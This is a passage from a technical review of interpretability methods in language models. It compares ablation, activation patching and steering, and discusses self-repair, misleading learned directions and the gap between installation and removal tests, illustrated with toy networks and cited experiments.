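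Other self-repair comes from neurons that counteract earlier heads. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the final feed-forward layer offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons responded on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

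### Every edit as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate already respond to the removed signal in the unedited model, and that an edit only changes the strength of that signal.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to label statements as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in a single fact. In each model, they identified a *core* of one or two neurons that strongly supports the correct answer. Suppose a core neuron has the value a on the statement shown and a′ on its partner, with a midpoint of m. Setting the neuron to any value v then gives a *dose*:

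λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The unedited value has a dose of +1, the partner's value has a dose of −1, and the midpoint has a dose of 0. Here are the doses for two invented pairs, assuming that the neuron's average over the dataset is 4:

| Edit | Neuron is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one | Neuron is 5 on the true statement and 4 on the false one |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Swap in the partner's value | −1 | −1 |
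| Mean ablation | 0 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | −2 | −9 |

Removal, as defined for a matched pair, always has a dose of −1. Zero ablation can push the neuron far past its value on the partner statement, by an amount that depends on the pair. The dose of mean ablation also varies, and its magnitude reached 5.1 in Ahmad and colleagues' data.

Substituting the value from a randomly chosen statement is about equally likely to give a dose near +1, if the statement is of the same kind, or near −1, if it is of the opposite kind. A dose near +1 changes almost nothing. This may explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw, since they also used random substitutes. But they measured self-repair across ordinary text, where there is no matched partner to define the dose.

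### Counterweights and relays

To measure how a later direction responds to the core, Ahmad and colleagues:

1. Set the core to a dose λ on one statement.
2. Run the partner statement with the core at the mirror-image dose, and record the later direction's value.
3. Copy that value into the run on the original statement.
4. Measure how much this reduces the model's preference for the correct answer. This is E(λ).

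E is positive if the direction supports the correct answer at that dose, and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they describe it with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, *own* is the direction's contribution when the core carries no information about which statement is true, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. As the core's signal weakens, the contribution of a *relay* (positive γ) falls and that of a *counterweight* (negative γ) rises.

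One neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The line predicts a contribution of −2.95 in the unedited model and −0.63 after a swap. The measured values were about −2.87 and −0.5. The neuron opposes the correct answer in both cases, but less strongly after the swap. Someone who compared only the two measurements would see a gain of 2.4 logits and might mistakenly think the neuron had become active to repair the damage.

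Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, selected because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They fitted lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, and found that 68 directions (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. They describe all 68 as following the law, but a nonzero slope shows only that a direction's contribution changes with the dose, not that the change is linear.

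Doses of +½ and −½, which they ran after fixing the lines, gave a better test of the shape. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range. Compared with the lines, interpolating between the nearest measured doses cut the squared error by a factor of about four, and a quadratic cut it by a factor of about six. The responses are therefore smooth and roughly linear, and most level off at doses beyond −1.

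Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, and in half the cases it would have pushed the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling also can't make a neuron switch from opposing an answer to supporting it, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. One neuron in Gemma did switch, from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements. The 4.5% figure is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because replacing an output with another value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters for deletions.

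### One mechanism or several?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on GPT-2 small's name circuit. They swapped the outputs of two name movers and measured ten later heads. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head that earlier research had found to suppress whichever name the model is about to output. Five of the seven backup name movers were also counterweights, but with slopes of only −0.02 to −0.13. The other two backup name movers showed no clear response.

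This makes standing counterweights a convincing explanation for part of self-repair, but a much weaker one for all of it. The third name mover could still respond after the swap, so the swap was a milder test than deleting all three. Ahmad and colleagues also say their results don't rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide some support for the older view that compensation has several causes. When they deleted the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to retrieving the right name, the damage to the output was 0.97 logits smaller than those heads' direct effects implied. Suppression heads subtracting less accounted for 0.32 logits of this difference, and the net response of all other heads and feed-forward layers accounted for 0.51. The remaining 0.14 or so came from rescaling. Gupta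 and colleagues did not test whether each response was linear, so some of the 0.51 could come from counterweights.

The amount of compensation also depends on the model. For a loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55, which left its output slightly better than before, while Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12. Results from small models may therefore exaggerate how much compensation weakens removal tests in larger ones.

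### What compensation does to installation and removal

The consequence for the two tests is an inference from the four runs, and these papers did not set out to test it. Suppose a behaviour equals 3d + r plus the response of some later component. The direction's value d and the rest of the state r are both 0 on the comparison input and 1 on the target input:

| Later component's response | Comparison run | Installation | Removal | Target run | Installation strength | Removal strength |
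|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Counterweight: −2d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear backup: 2r − 2d | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Switch-on backup: 2r − 2d if positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A counterweight and a linear backup each weaken installation and removal by the same amount, because they counteract any change in the direction's signal, whether an edit adds the signal or removes it. The switch-on backup activates only when the rest of the state supports the behaviour but the direction's signal is missing. This happens after removal but not after installation, so the backup weakens only removal and produces the same pattern as an OR gate.

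Both backups are inactive on both unedited inputs, and both have the same effect on removal, so finding that a head is inactive until something fails doesn't show which kind it is. A straight-line response to the dose isn't enough either, because the switch-on backup's output also rises in a straight line as removal gradually lowers d in the target run. Unlike the other backup's output, it stays at zero when installation raises d in the comparison run. Ahmad and colleagues' E(λ) combines values from both statements, so it can't separate the two cases.

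The answers their models gave can, because swapping the core on a true statement is a removal test and swapping it on a false statement is an installation test. For 50 pairs in Qwen2.5-7B, these are the average logits for "True" minus those for "False":

| | Core from false statement | Core from true statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest from false statement** | −11.86 | −7.16 |
| **Rest from true statement** | 1.12 | 6.38 |

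Installation has a strength of 0.26 and removal has a strength of 0.29. The core has at least one large counterweight, the neuron in layer 27, and yet the tests almost agree, as they should if the compensation is mostly linear. (Ahmad and colleagues report that Qwen's core is responsible for 55% of the total effect, but this figure is the sum of the two strengths.)

Rescaling can make the tests disagree, because the scale depends on the direction and the rest together. If the behaviour were (d + r) / √(1 + d² + r²), installation would have a strength of 0.61 and removal 0.39. But the scale in that example increases by 73% between the two unedited inputs, whereas swapping the core changed it by at most about 8% in the three models that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Rescaling is therefore unlikely to cause a large disagreement when researchers use matched values.

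A linear counterweight therefore can't explain Llama's removal strength of 0.07 for the familiarity direction, because it would have weakened installation too. A switch-on backup could explain it, but would have to restore about 0.8 of the natural contrast after removal and do almost nothing after installation. Researchers could test this by repeating the removal while holding suspected backup components at their unedited values, as Gong and colleagues did with the name circuit. If the model then declined far fewer questions, those components were compensating. Researchers couldn't hold all the later components fixed, because the direction can affect the reply only through them.

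### Searching for a backup circuit

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a whole backup circuit instead of individual heads. They used pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. In GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they found a circuit that passed a sufficiency test: copying its activity from one prompt into the other restored at least 85% of the difference between them. It also passed a necessity test, because removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 10% of the difference.

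They then deleted each circuit and repeated the search among the remaining connections. The best circuit they found restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best circuit restored between 2% and 6%.

Punzo and colleagues note that the search could have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections, or one that would appear only with different prompts or a different measure of success. The search was also unlikely to find much, because removing 20 connections had already destroyed the behaviour even though the rest of the network could still change in response. The same search would be more informative for a behaviour that survives removal, such as Llama's tendency to decline questions about unknown names.

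The choice of which connections to delete may also have disabled potential backups. One of the most important connections carries the input to the first feed-forward layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Deleting that connection could remove information a backup needs to choose between a person and a thing.

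## Installation that works through routes the model does not normally use

Removing a direction can have little effect even when a model relies on it, because of redundancy and compensation. Installing a direction can mislead in the opposite way, by producing a behaviour through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

Consider an edit that swaps a direction's value between two inputs. Let Δ be the difference between their activations at the site. Let w be the gradient of the behaviour there, a vector that gives how fast the behaviour changes as the activation moves in each direction. For small changes, the effect of the swap is approximately:

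effect ≈ (v·Δ) × (v·w)

The first factor is how far the two inputs' activations differ along v, and the second is how strongly later layers respond to changes along v. In steering, the researcher's chosen α replaces the first factor. Steering along v can therefore work well even if activations have the same value along v on every ordinary input, as long as later layers would respond to a change in that value.

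### Edits outside the natural range

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) notes that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer. Vectors this long can make the text less fluent, and the paper tries to repair this by passing steered activations through a generative model of natural ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage as growing steadily with the vector's length, which is an assumption and not a measurement. Effects at extreme values are also a poor guide to effects at natural ones. For example, the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B steers the model strongly at extreme values but has little effect within its natural range.

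The path of steering matters as well as the distance. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along a surface fitted to the model's own activations, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along the surface gave outputs closer to those the model produces without intervention.

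Installation and removal can create unnatural states even though they use values from real inputs. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The only convex shapes that avoid this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

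The same paper also examined three common methods in language models: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other.

The movement is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. It is a problem if it switches on a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with a four-number activation that feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

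- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network predicts class A if the three outputs sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
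| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B activation plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Unit 3 is inactive for all four natural activations, but it is the only reason the first edited activation is classified as A. The second is classified as A because of unit 1, which is also active for natural class A activations.

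Subtracting the same vector from the class A activations brings both sums to zero, which eliminates the whole average contrast of 0.375. Adding it to class B reproduces the whole contrast. The strength is therefore 1 on both tests, even though two thirds of the installed total comes from a unit that never fires on natural inputs.

Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class and an extra input. The first edited activation still gives class A when the extra input is small, but it gives class C once that input exceeds 0.75, even though no unedited activation would give class C at those values.

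One way to keep edited activations closer to natural ones is to train distributed alignment search with an added penalty for unnatural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty did this without making the edits less successful. In a small synthetic task, directions that had produced less natural activations in training transferred less well to new classes, and the degree of unnaturalness explained 73% of the variation in transfer. This is some evidence that unnatural activations make the results less general, though the setting was very simple.

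*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steered activations may not match those from any prompt. The evidence comes from two practical searches, and a failed search can't rule out prompts it didn't try. An exact match is also a very strict standard. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so even an endless list of them would cover almost none of the activation space, and nearly any edit, however small, would produce an activation that no prompt produces. It matters more whether later layers process the edited state differently from the states that prompts produce.

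### Steering vectors are not unique

If many vectors steer a behaviour equally well, success with one can't show which direction the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument using J, the matrix of gradients of the output logits with respect to the activation. A small steering vector v changes the logits by about Jv. If Ju = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have about the same effect. There are infinitely many choices of u whenever the rank of J is lower than the dimension of the activation.

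They tested steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each steering vector v, they generated random vectors u at right angles to v and compared steering with v against steering with v + u. Classifiers then scored the replies for the trait. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, below the 0.2 they had chosen as the limit for a negligible difference.

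This is less surprising than it sounds, because v + u still contains all of v. The experiment shows that a random addition doesn't interfere much with the trait. It doesn't show that u would work by itself or that the additions had no effect. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the next-token logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding u moved them by another 40.9. The outputs changed considerably in ways the classifiers didn't detect.

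Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding u moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v also removes v's own effect. If all three vectors moved the logits by similar amounts in unrelated directions, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. In Qwen, at least, vectors at right angles to v seem to have been no less disruptive than any others.

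The paper's comparison of two ways to find a steering vector is also hard to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, the difference of means and the main direction of variation pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet replies steered with each vector received similar scores. This could happen if many directions can control sentiment, or if neither vector changed the score much.

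Small additions can be harmful. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which the effect of a steering vector curves most sharply. Removing the components along these directions barely changed the steering vector, which kept a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original. But steering along the sharp directions alone reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested, on 53% to 100% of inputs.

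Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many directions have no effect by measuring how activations vary. Across 200 prompts, Llama's activations varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. They call the remaining dimensions inert but acknowledge that they did not check this against J. Low variation is weak evidence that a direction is inert, because later layers might respond strongly to a direction along which activations rarely move.

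### A direction that passes both tests

Steering only changes an activation along a vector, whereas a swap also reads a value along it. Makelov and colleagues use a network with three hidden units to show how a direction can read from one part of an activation and write to another. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

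Unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 also holds x, but it is *causally disconnected*, meaning that changing its value would not affect the output. Unit 2 is *dormant*, meaning that it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if its value were changed.

Let the comparison input be 1 and the target input be 5, and take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of units 1 and 2. The projections differ by 4/√2, so installation adds (2, 2, 0) to the comparison state:

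(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5

Removal subtracts the same amount from the target state:

(5, 0, 5) − (2, 2, 0) = (3, −2, 5), which gives an output of −4 + 5 = 1

| Direction | Output after installation | Output after removal | Strength on both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
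| Opposite mixture (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −3 | 9 | −1 |

The mixture scores exactly as well as unit 3, although neither unit 1 nor unit 2 has any effect alone. It differs between the inputs because of unit 1, and it changes the output because of unit 2. Directional ablation doesn't reveal the problem either, because deleting the mixture from the state for any x leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), which gives an output of 0.

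The network is linear, so the interaction is zero and the installation and removal tests have to agree. Their agreement therefore doesn't prove that a network uses a direction.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

The feed-forward layers of a transformer contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers computes 3,072 hidden numbers, which a matrix converts into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything later. They can still hold information, because the layer computes its hidden numbers from the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading mixtures in any feed-forward layer between a component that writes a piece of information and another that reads it.

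They tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Some attention heads detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this to pick the other name. The prompts in each pair differ only in the order of the names:

- "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
- "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The right answer is "Mary" in both, so there is no natural contrast to divide by. Instead, the measure is the share of the model's preference for the right name that a swap eliminates. It exceeds 100% if the model comes to prefer the wrong name on average. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in the hidden activation of the layer-8 feed-forward block and another in the residual stream just after it:

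| Part swapped | Feed-forward hidden activation | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping the whole feed-forward activation slightly strengthens the right answer, so the layer doesn't normally carry the information about position. A single direction within it nevertheless eliminates almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappears without the part of the direction that can't influence anything later. In the residual stream, the three results are much closer together. (No direction there is disconnected from everything later, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the three name movers don't read it.)

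They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers. This is the best evidence that the route doesn't depend on anything the layer learned.

### The dispute over "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see the results as facts about how networks distribute information over many units. Natural inputs cause variation in every direction that earlier layers write to, but not all of that variation has to affect the output. A direction that faithfully represents some piece of information may therefore have a disconnected part.

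Their counterexample is unit 3 in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so moving along (0, −0.4, 0.8) has no effect on the output. Subtracting this disconnected part from unit 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Installing the value from input 5 along this remainder in the run on input 1 raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. A check for disconnected parts would therefore wrongly reject unit 3.

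This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping values along the line that the remainder spans, which means scaling it back to length one. After rescaling, the output is 5 and unit 3 keeps its full effect, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse. The misleading mixture doesn't fail the check, though, because it keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling, more than unit 3 does, and all of it with rescaling. The network has only one output, so every direction leaves a remainder along the same line, (0, 2, 1), and the check can't distinguish the two directions. It may work better in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

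Makelov and colleagues concede that calling the mixture false assumes that the original units are the right parts to reason about. Rotating the toy network's hidden coordinates makes the mixture the unit that carries the signal, and turns the other two directions into a disconnected unit and a dormant one. They argue that the assumption is better justified in real models, where attention heads and feed-forward layers do different kinds of work.

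They also consider another reading of the GPT-2 result, that the feed-forward layer contains two meaningful directions whose effects cancel. This reading also fits the data, but it would require strong effects to cancel almost exactly and is hard to reconcile with the result for random weights.

Wu and colleagues also question whether the effect in GPT-2 is large enough to need explaining. The swaps in the feed-forward layer made the model choose the wrong name in 0% to 4.2% of cases, even though GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also warn that a ratio of logit differences can exaggerate small effects. If an edit lowered the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would halve, but the model would still choose the right name.

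That objection would be stronger if the original preference were as small as in their example. On average, GPT-2 gave the right name a logit 3.5 higher than the wrong one, or odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of this difference lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change even though the right name is still more likely. As Makelov and colleagues point out, GPT-2 spreads the task over many components, and three contributions of that size would reverse the choice.

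The two groups argue over terminology, but both concluded that the feed-forward layer carries hardly any information about position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the feed-forward layer.

Their criticism of a second experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues had trained directions that made GPT-2 XL complete a fact wrongly, for instance by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They tested each direction on the same pair of facts they had used to train it. Such training may find a direction that only produces one particular answer, so the direction's success is weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

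### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, swapping the learned direction eliminated 140.7% of the preference for the right name, while swapping the entire activation eliminated 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how part of an activation can have more effect than the whole. If a set of unit directions v are at right angles to one another and together span the activation space, their approximate effects, (v·Δ)(v·w), add up to Δ·w, the approximate effect of swapping the whole activation. This holds as long as the changes are small enough for later layers to respond in proportion. In that case, one part can exceed the whole only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

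The toy network contains an example. Unit 3 and the two mixtures are at right angles to one another, and their strengths of 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1, the strength of the whole state.

Swapping one part of the state can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state. Suppose that the two inputs' activations differ by Δ = (1, 0) and that the gradient is w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and swapping only along the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The halfway swap has a larger effect than the whole swap because it also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the inputs don't differ. Swapping along the perpendicular direction as well cancels that movement.

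If the angle between Δ and w is θ, and all pairs share the same w, the largest effect that any single direction can have is:

largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 when Δ and w point the same way, and it grows without limit as the angle between them approaches 90°. In the toy network the angle is about 72°, so some direction would transfer 2.08 times the full effect. At the last layer of the language models that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. Most of what changes between two inputs has little to do with the answer, so there is a lot of variation that training can use to find such a direction.

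### The training objective decides how far a direction goes

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions on 90 tasks in 14 models ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used each pair of inputs both ways, so their results average installation and removal. They first edited the last layer's output at the last token, where swapping the whole state always reproduces the natural contrast exactly.

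Distributed alignment search is usually trained with cross-entropy, which rewards making the other input's answer as probable as possible. Directions trained this way exceeded the natural contrast in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could. Their median strength was between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the same initial directions to match the natural contrast, the median result was within 3% of it.

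At most sites inside a network, patching the whole state reproduces only part of the contrast. In six small models, directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 such sites. Training the directions to match the natural contrast didn't help, because that target was still larger than the effect the site normally has. Training them to match the effect of the whole state at that site removed most of the excess.

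At 4,300 of these sites, the learned direction had an effect even though patching the whole state, alone or together with another part of the same layer, had no significant positive effect. The direction's median effect at these sites was only 0.04 times the natural contrast, but one in ten effects was above 0.43 times.

A direction can have an inflated effect without being trained. The difference of means and the average gradient each had slightly less effect than the whole state when summed over the sites. A direction halfway between them, which needed no training, had 2.11 times the effect of the whole state.

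On the benchmark CausalGym, the median score for distributed alignment search is two to three times that of whole-state patching, mostly because its objective rewards larger effects. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that it isolates information better than other methods. Sampling error may also explain some scores above 100%. Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b with a score of 110%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, but the interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the result is compatible with no excess over 100%.

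Whole-state patching is a good reference because it involves no training and transfers everything that differs at the site. However, it measures only the size of an effect. In the toy network, patching the misleading mixture has the same effect as patching the whole state, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the problem. In GPT-2's residual stream, patching the direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, yet Makelov and colleagues have good independent evidence that the direction is close to one the model uses, because it resembles the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. A larger effect than that of whole-state patching is too large to attribute to the model's normal computation, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the direction is wrong.

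### How an unused route can look like an OR gate

Inflation raises the effects of installation and removal equally when later layers respond in proportion to the edit. Attention doesn't respond in proportion, so the two tests can give different results.

Suppose an attention head at the last token gives one word an attention weight of 0.02. Raising the head's score for that word by 5 increases the weight to 0.75, so most of what the head copies now comes from that word. Lowering the score by 5 reduces the weight to 0.0001, which makes almost no difference because the weight was already so small.

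One of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples shows this pattern. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B short film reviews, such as one that calls a film sweet and says "I cherished it", and measured whether the model preferred "terrible" or "great" as a verdict. Swapping the whole state at the verb in layer 10 produced only 0.09 of the natural contrast, while editing along a learned direction there produced 0.86. Nearly all of this excess disappeared when they froze the attention weights at their unedited values.

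The 0.86 is an average over both directions of the swap. Putting the value from a negative review into a positive one raised the last token's attention to the verb and moved the verdict a long way. Putting the value from a positive review into a negative one lowered that attention and moved the verdict by only 0.03. If the training run that gave the 0.03 was typical, the first kind of swap would have moved the verdict by about 1.7 on average.

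For the behaviour of giving a negative verdict, the installation strength is about 1.7 and the removal strength is 0.03. The model may make little use of this site to begin with, as the small effect of the whole state suggests, and installation may have opened a route through attention. This explanation for the gap is more likely here than the usual ones, which are a backup copy of the information or compensation by later layers.

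Across all the sites in the six small models, freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess over whole-state patching, so this kind of route is common for learned directions. It is less likely to explain the gap for Llama's familiarity direction, which is a difference of means, because such directions rarely had a larger effect than whole-state patching in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments. Those experiments used base models and more closely matched inputs, though, so the comparison is only suggestive. Copying the entire activation at the last token of the name would test this directly. If that made Llama decline far fewer questions about known names than installing the direction does, the direction would be working through a route the model does not normally use.

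## Removal that breaks a behaviour the direction cannot produce alone

Gemma's familiarity direction has a removal strength of 0.61 and an installation strength of 0.27, the opposite of the pattern that an unused route can produce. Researchers often call such a direction "necessary but not sufficient". The behaviour may need the direction together with something else, or removing the direction may have damaged a computation unrelated to the information it carries.

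### Ingredients and background conditions

Bread dough rises only if it is warm and contains yeast and water. Suppose the target dough meets all three conditions, while the comparison dough is cold and has water but no yeast. Both contain salt, which dough can rise without.

| Ingredient | Comparison dough gets the target's amount | Target dough gets the comparison's amount | Target dough gets none |
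|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise |
| Water | Doesn't rise | Rises | Doesn't rise |
| Salt | Doesn't rise | Rises | Rises |

Yeast behaves like the direction in the AND table. Adding it to the comparison dough fails only because that dough isn't warm enough. Water is a background condition. Both doughs have the same amount, so swapping it between them has no effect, but dough without it won't rise. If a baker tries to remove the salt by rinsing the dough under a tap, the dough won't rise, but only because rinsing ruined it.

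When both prompts are English questions, a direction that marks text as English could be a background condition. Its projection would be about the same in both runs, so installation and removal would barely change it. Directional ablation would change the projection and might ruin the reply. Studies that test necessity with ablation will therefore detect background conditions that removal would leave nearly unchanged.

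Installing a direction together with its suspected partner can test whether the behaviour depends on the combination. It does if each has little effect alone but the two produce the behaviour together, a result that damage is very unlikely to cause. For Gemma, this would mean finding a second signal that, when installed with the familiarity direction, raises refusals by more than the sum of their separate effects.

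### One head among hundreds

Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, studied how vision-language models answer questions such as whether one object is to the left or right of another. They paired each image with a version in which the objects had swapped places. They copied each attention head's output from the run on one image into the run on the other, and ranked the heads by installation strength, which is how much of the logit difference between the two answers the copied output restored.

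To test necessity, they replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with averages over the dataset. Very few heads had to go before the model lost at least 90% of its preference for its original answer:

| | Gemma3-4B | Ministral3-3B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the language model | 272 | 832 | 1,152 |
| Heads ablated, highest-ranked first (median) | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Heads ablated, random order (median) | 91 | 208 | 576 |

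Ablating heads in random order shows that the loss depends on which heads are removed, not just how many. In Gemma, ablating the top one or two heads reversed the model's answers on some datasets, including left–right questions about coloured dots. Ablating four brought the preference back to about zero. Stöhr and colleagues conclude that the lower-ranked heads oppose the top one.

The sufficiency test kept the highest-ranked heads intact and replaced the output of every other head with its average. The models recovered more than half of their preference only when about 70% or more of the heads stayed intact, so no small set of heads could do the task alone.

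Gemma's top head seems necessary, and it also passes the installation test for sufficiency. Copying its output into an otherwise normal run fully restored the other image's answer, a score of 1. The head fails only when almost every other head has stopped responding to the image and the question, which may remove information it needs to work. The averages also appear to be the same for all text tokens, which would erase differences such as which object the question named first.

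Keeping heads in random order gave similar results, so this sufficiency test shows little about any particular head. It shows that the task needs much of the network to work, but it can't distinguish heads that compute spatial relations from heads that, for example, track the question.

Steering gives more evidence that the top heads matter in an intact model. If h is a head's output, μ is its average and v is the direction that separates opposite answers, the edit is:

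h' = h + α((h − μ)·v)v

With α = 2.75, the edit makes the head's deviation from its average along v 3.75 times as large. Editing a single head for each type of question raised Gemma's accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points. It didn't help with questions about which object was in front, where Gemma's accuracy had been at chance, because the edit can only amplify a signal that the rest of the network has already supplied.

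### Edits that scramble the output

In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers damaged models by switching off sets of attention heads, aiming to make them tell stories in ways that resemble aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They trained a classifier to distinguish several types of aphasic speech, ordinary speech and "model scrambles", such as repetitive loops and stray brackets. In 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, their search found a set of heads, or *lesion*, that produced the intended kind of speech when switched off.

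They also computed directions for types of aphasia by subtracting the models' average activations on healthy speakers' transcripts from those on patients' transcripts. Adding the direction for Broca's aphasia, in which people speak in short, effortful phrases, made the classifier label the answers of all 11 intact models as Broca's. The researchers then tried to reverse each lesion by editing the lesioned model. They counted a lesion as undone if the answer lost its aphasia label:

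| Edit to the lesioned model | Lesions undone |
|---|---|
| Delete the lesion's own direction after every layer | 53 of 54 |
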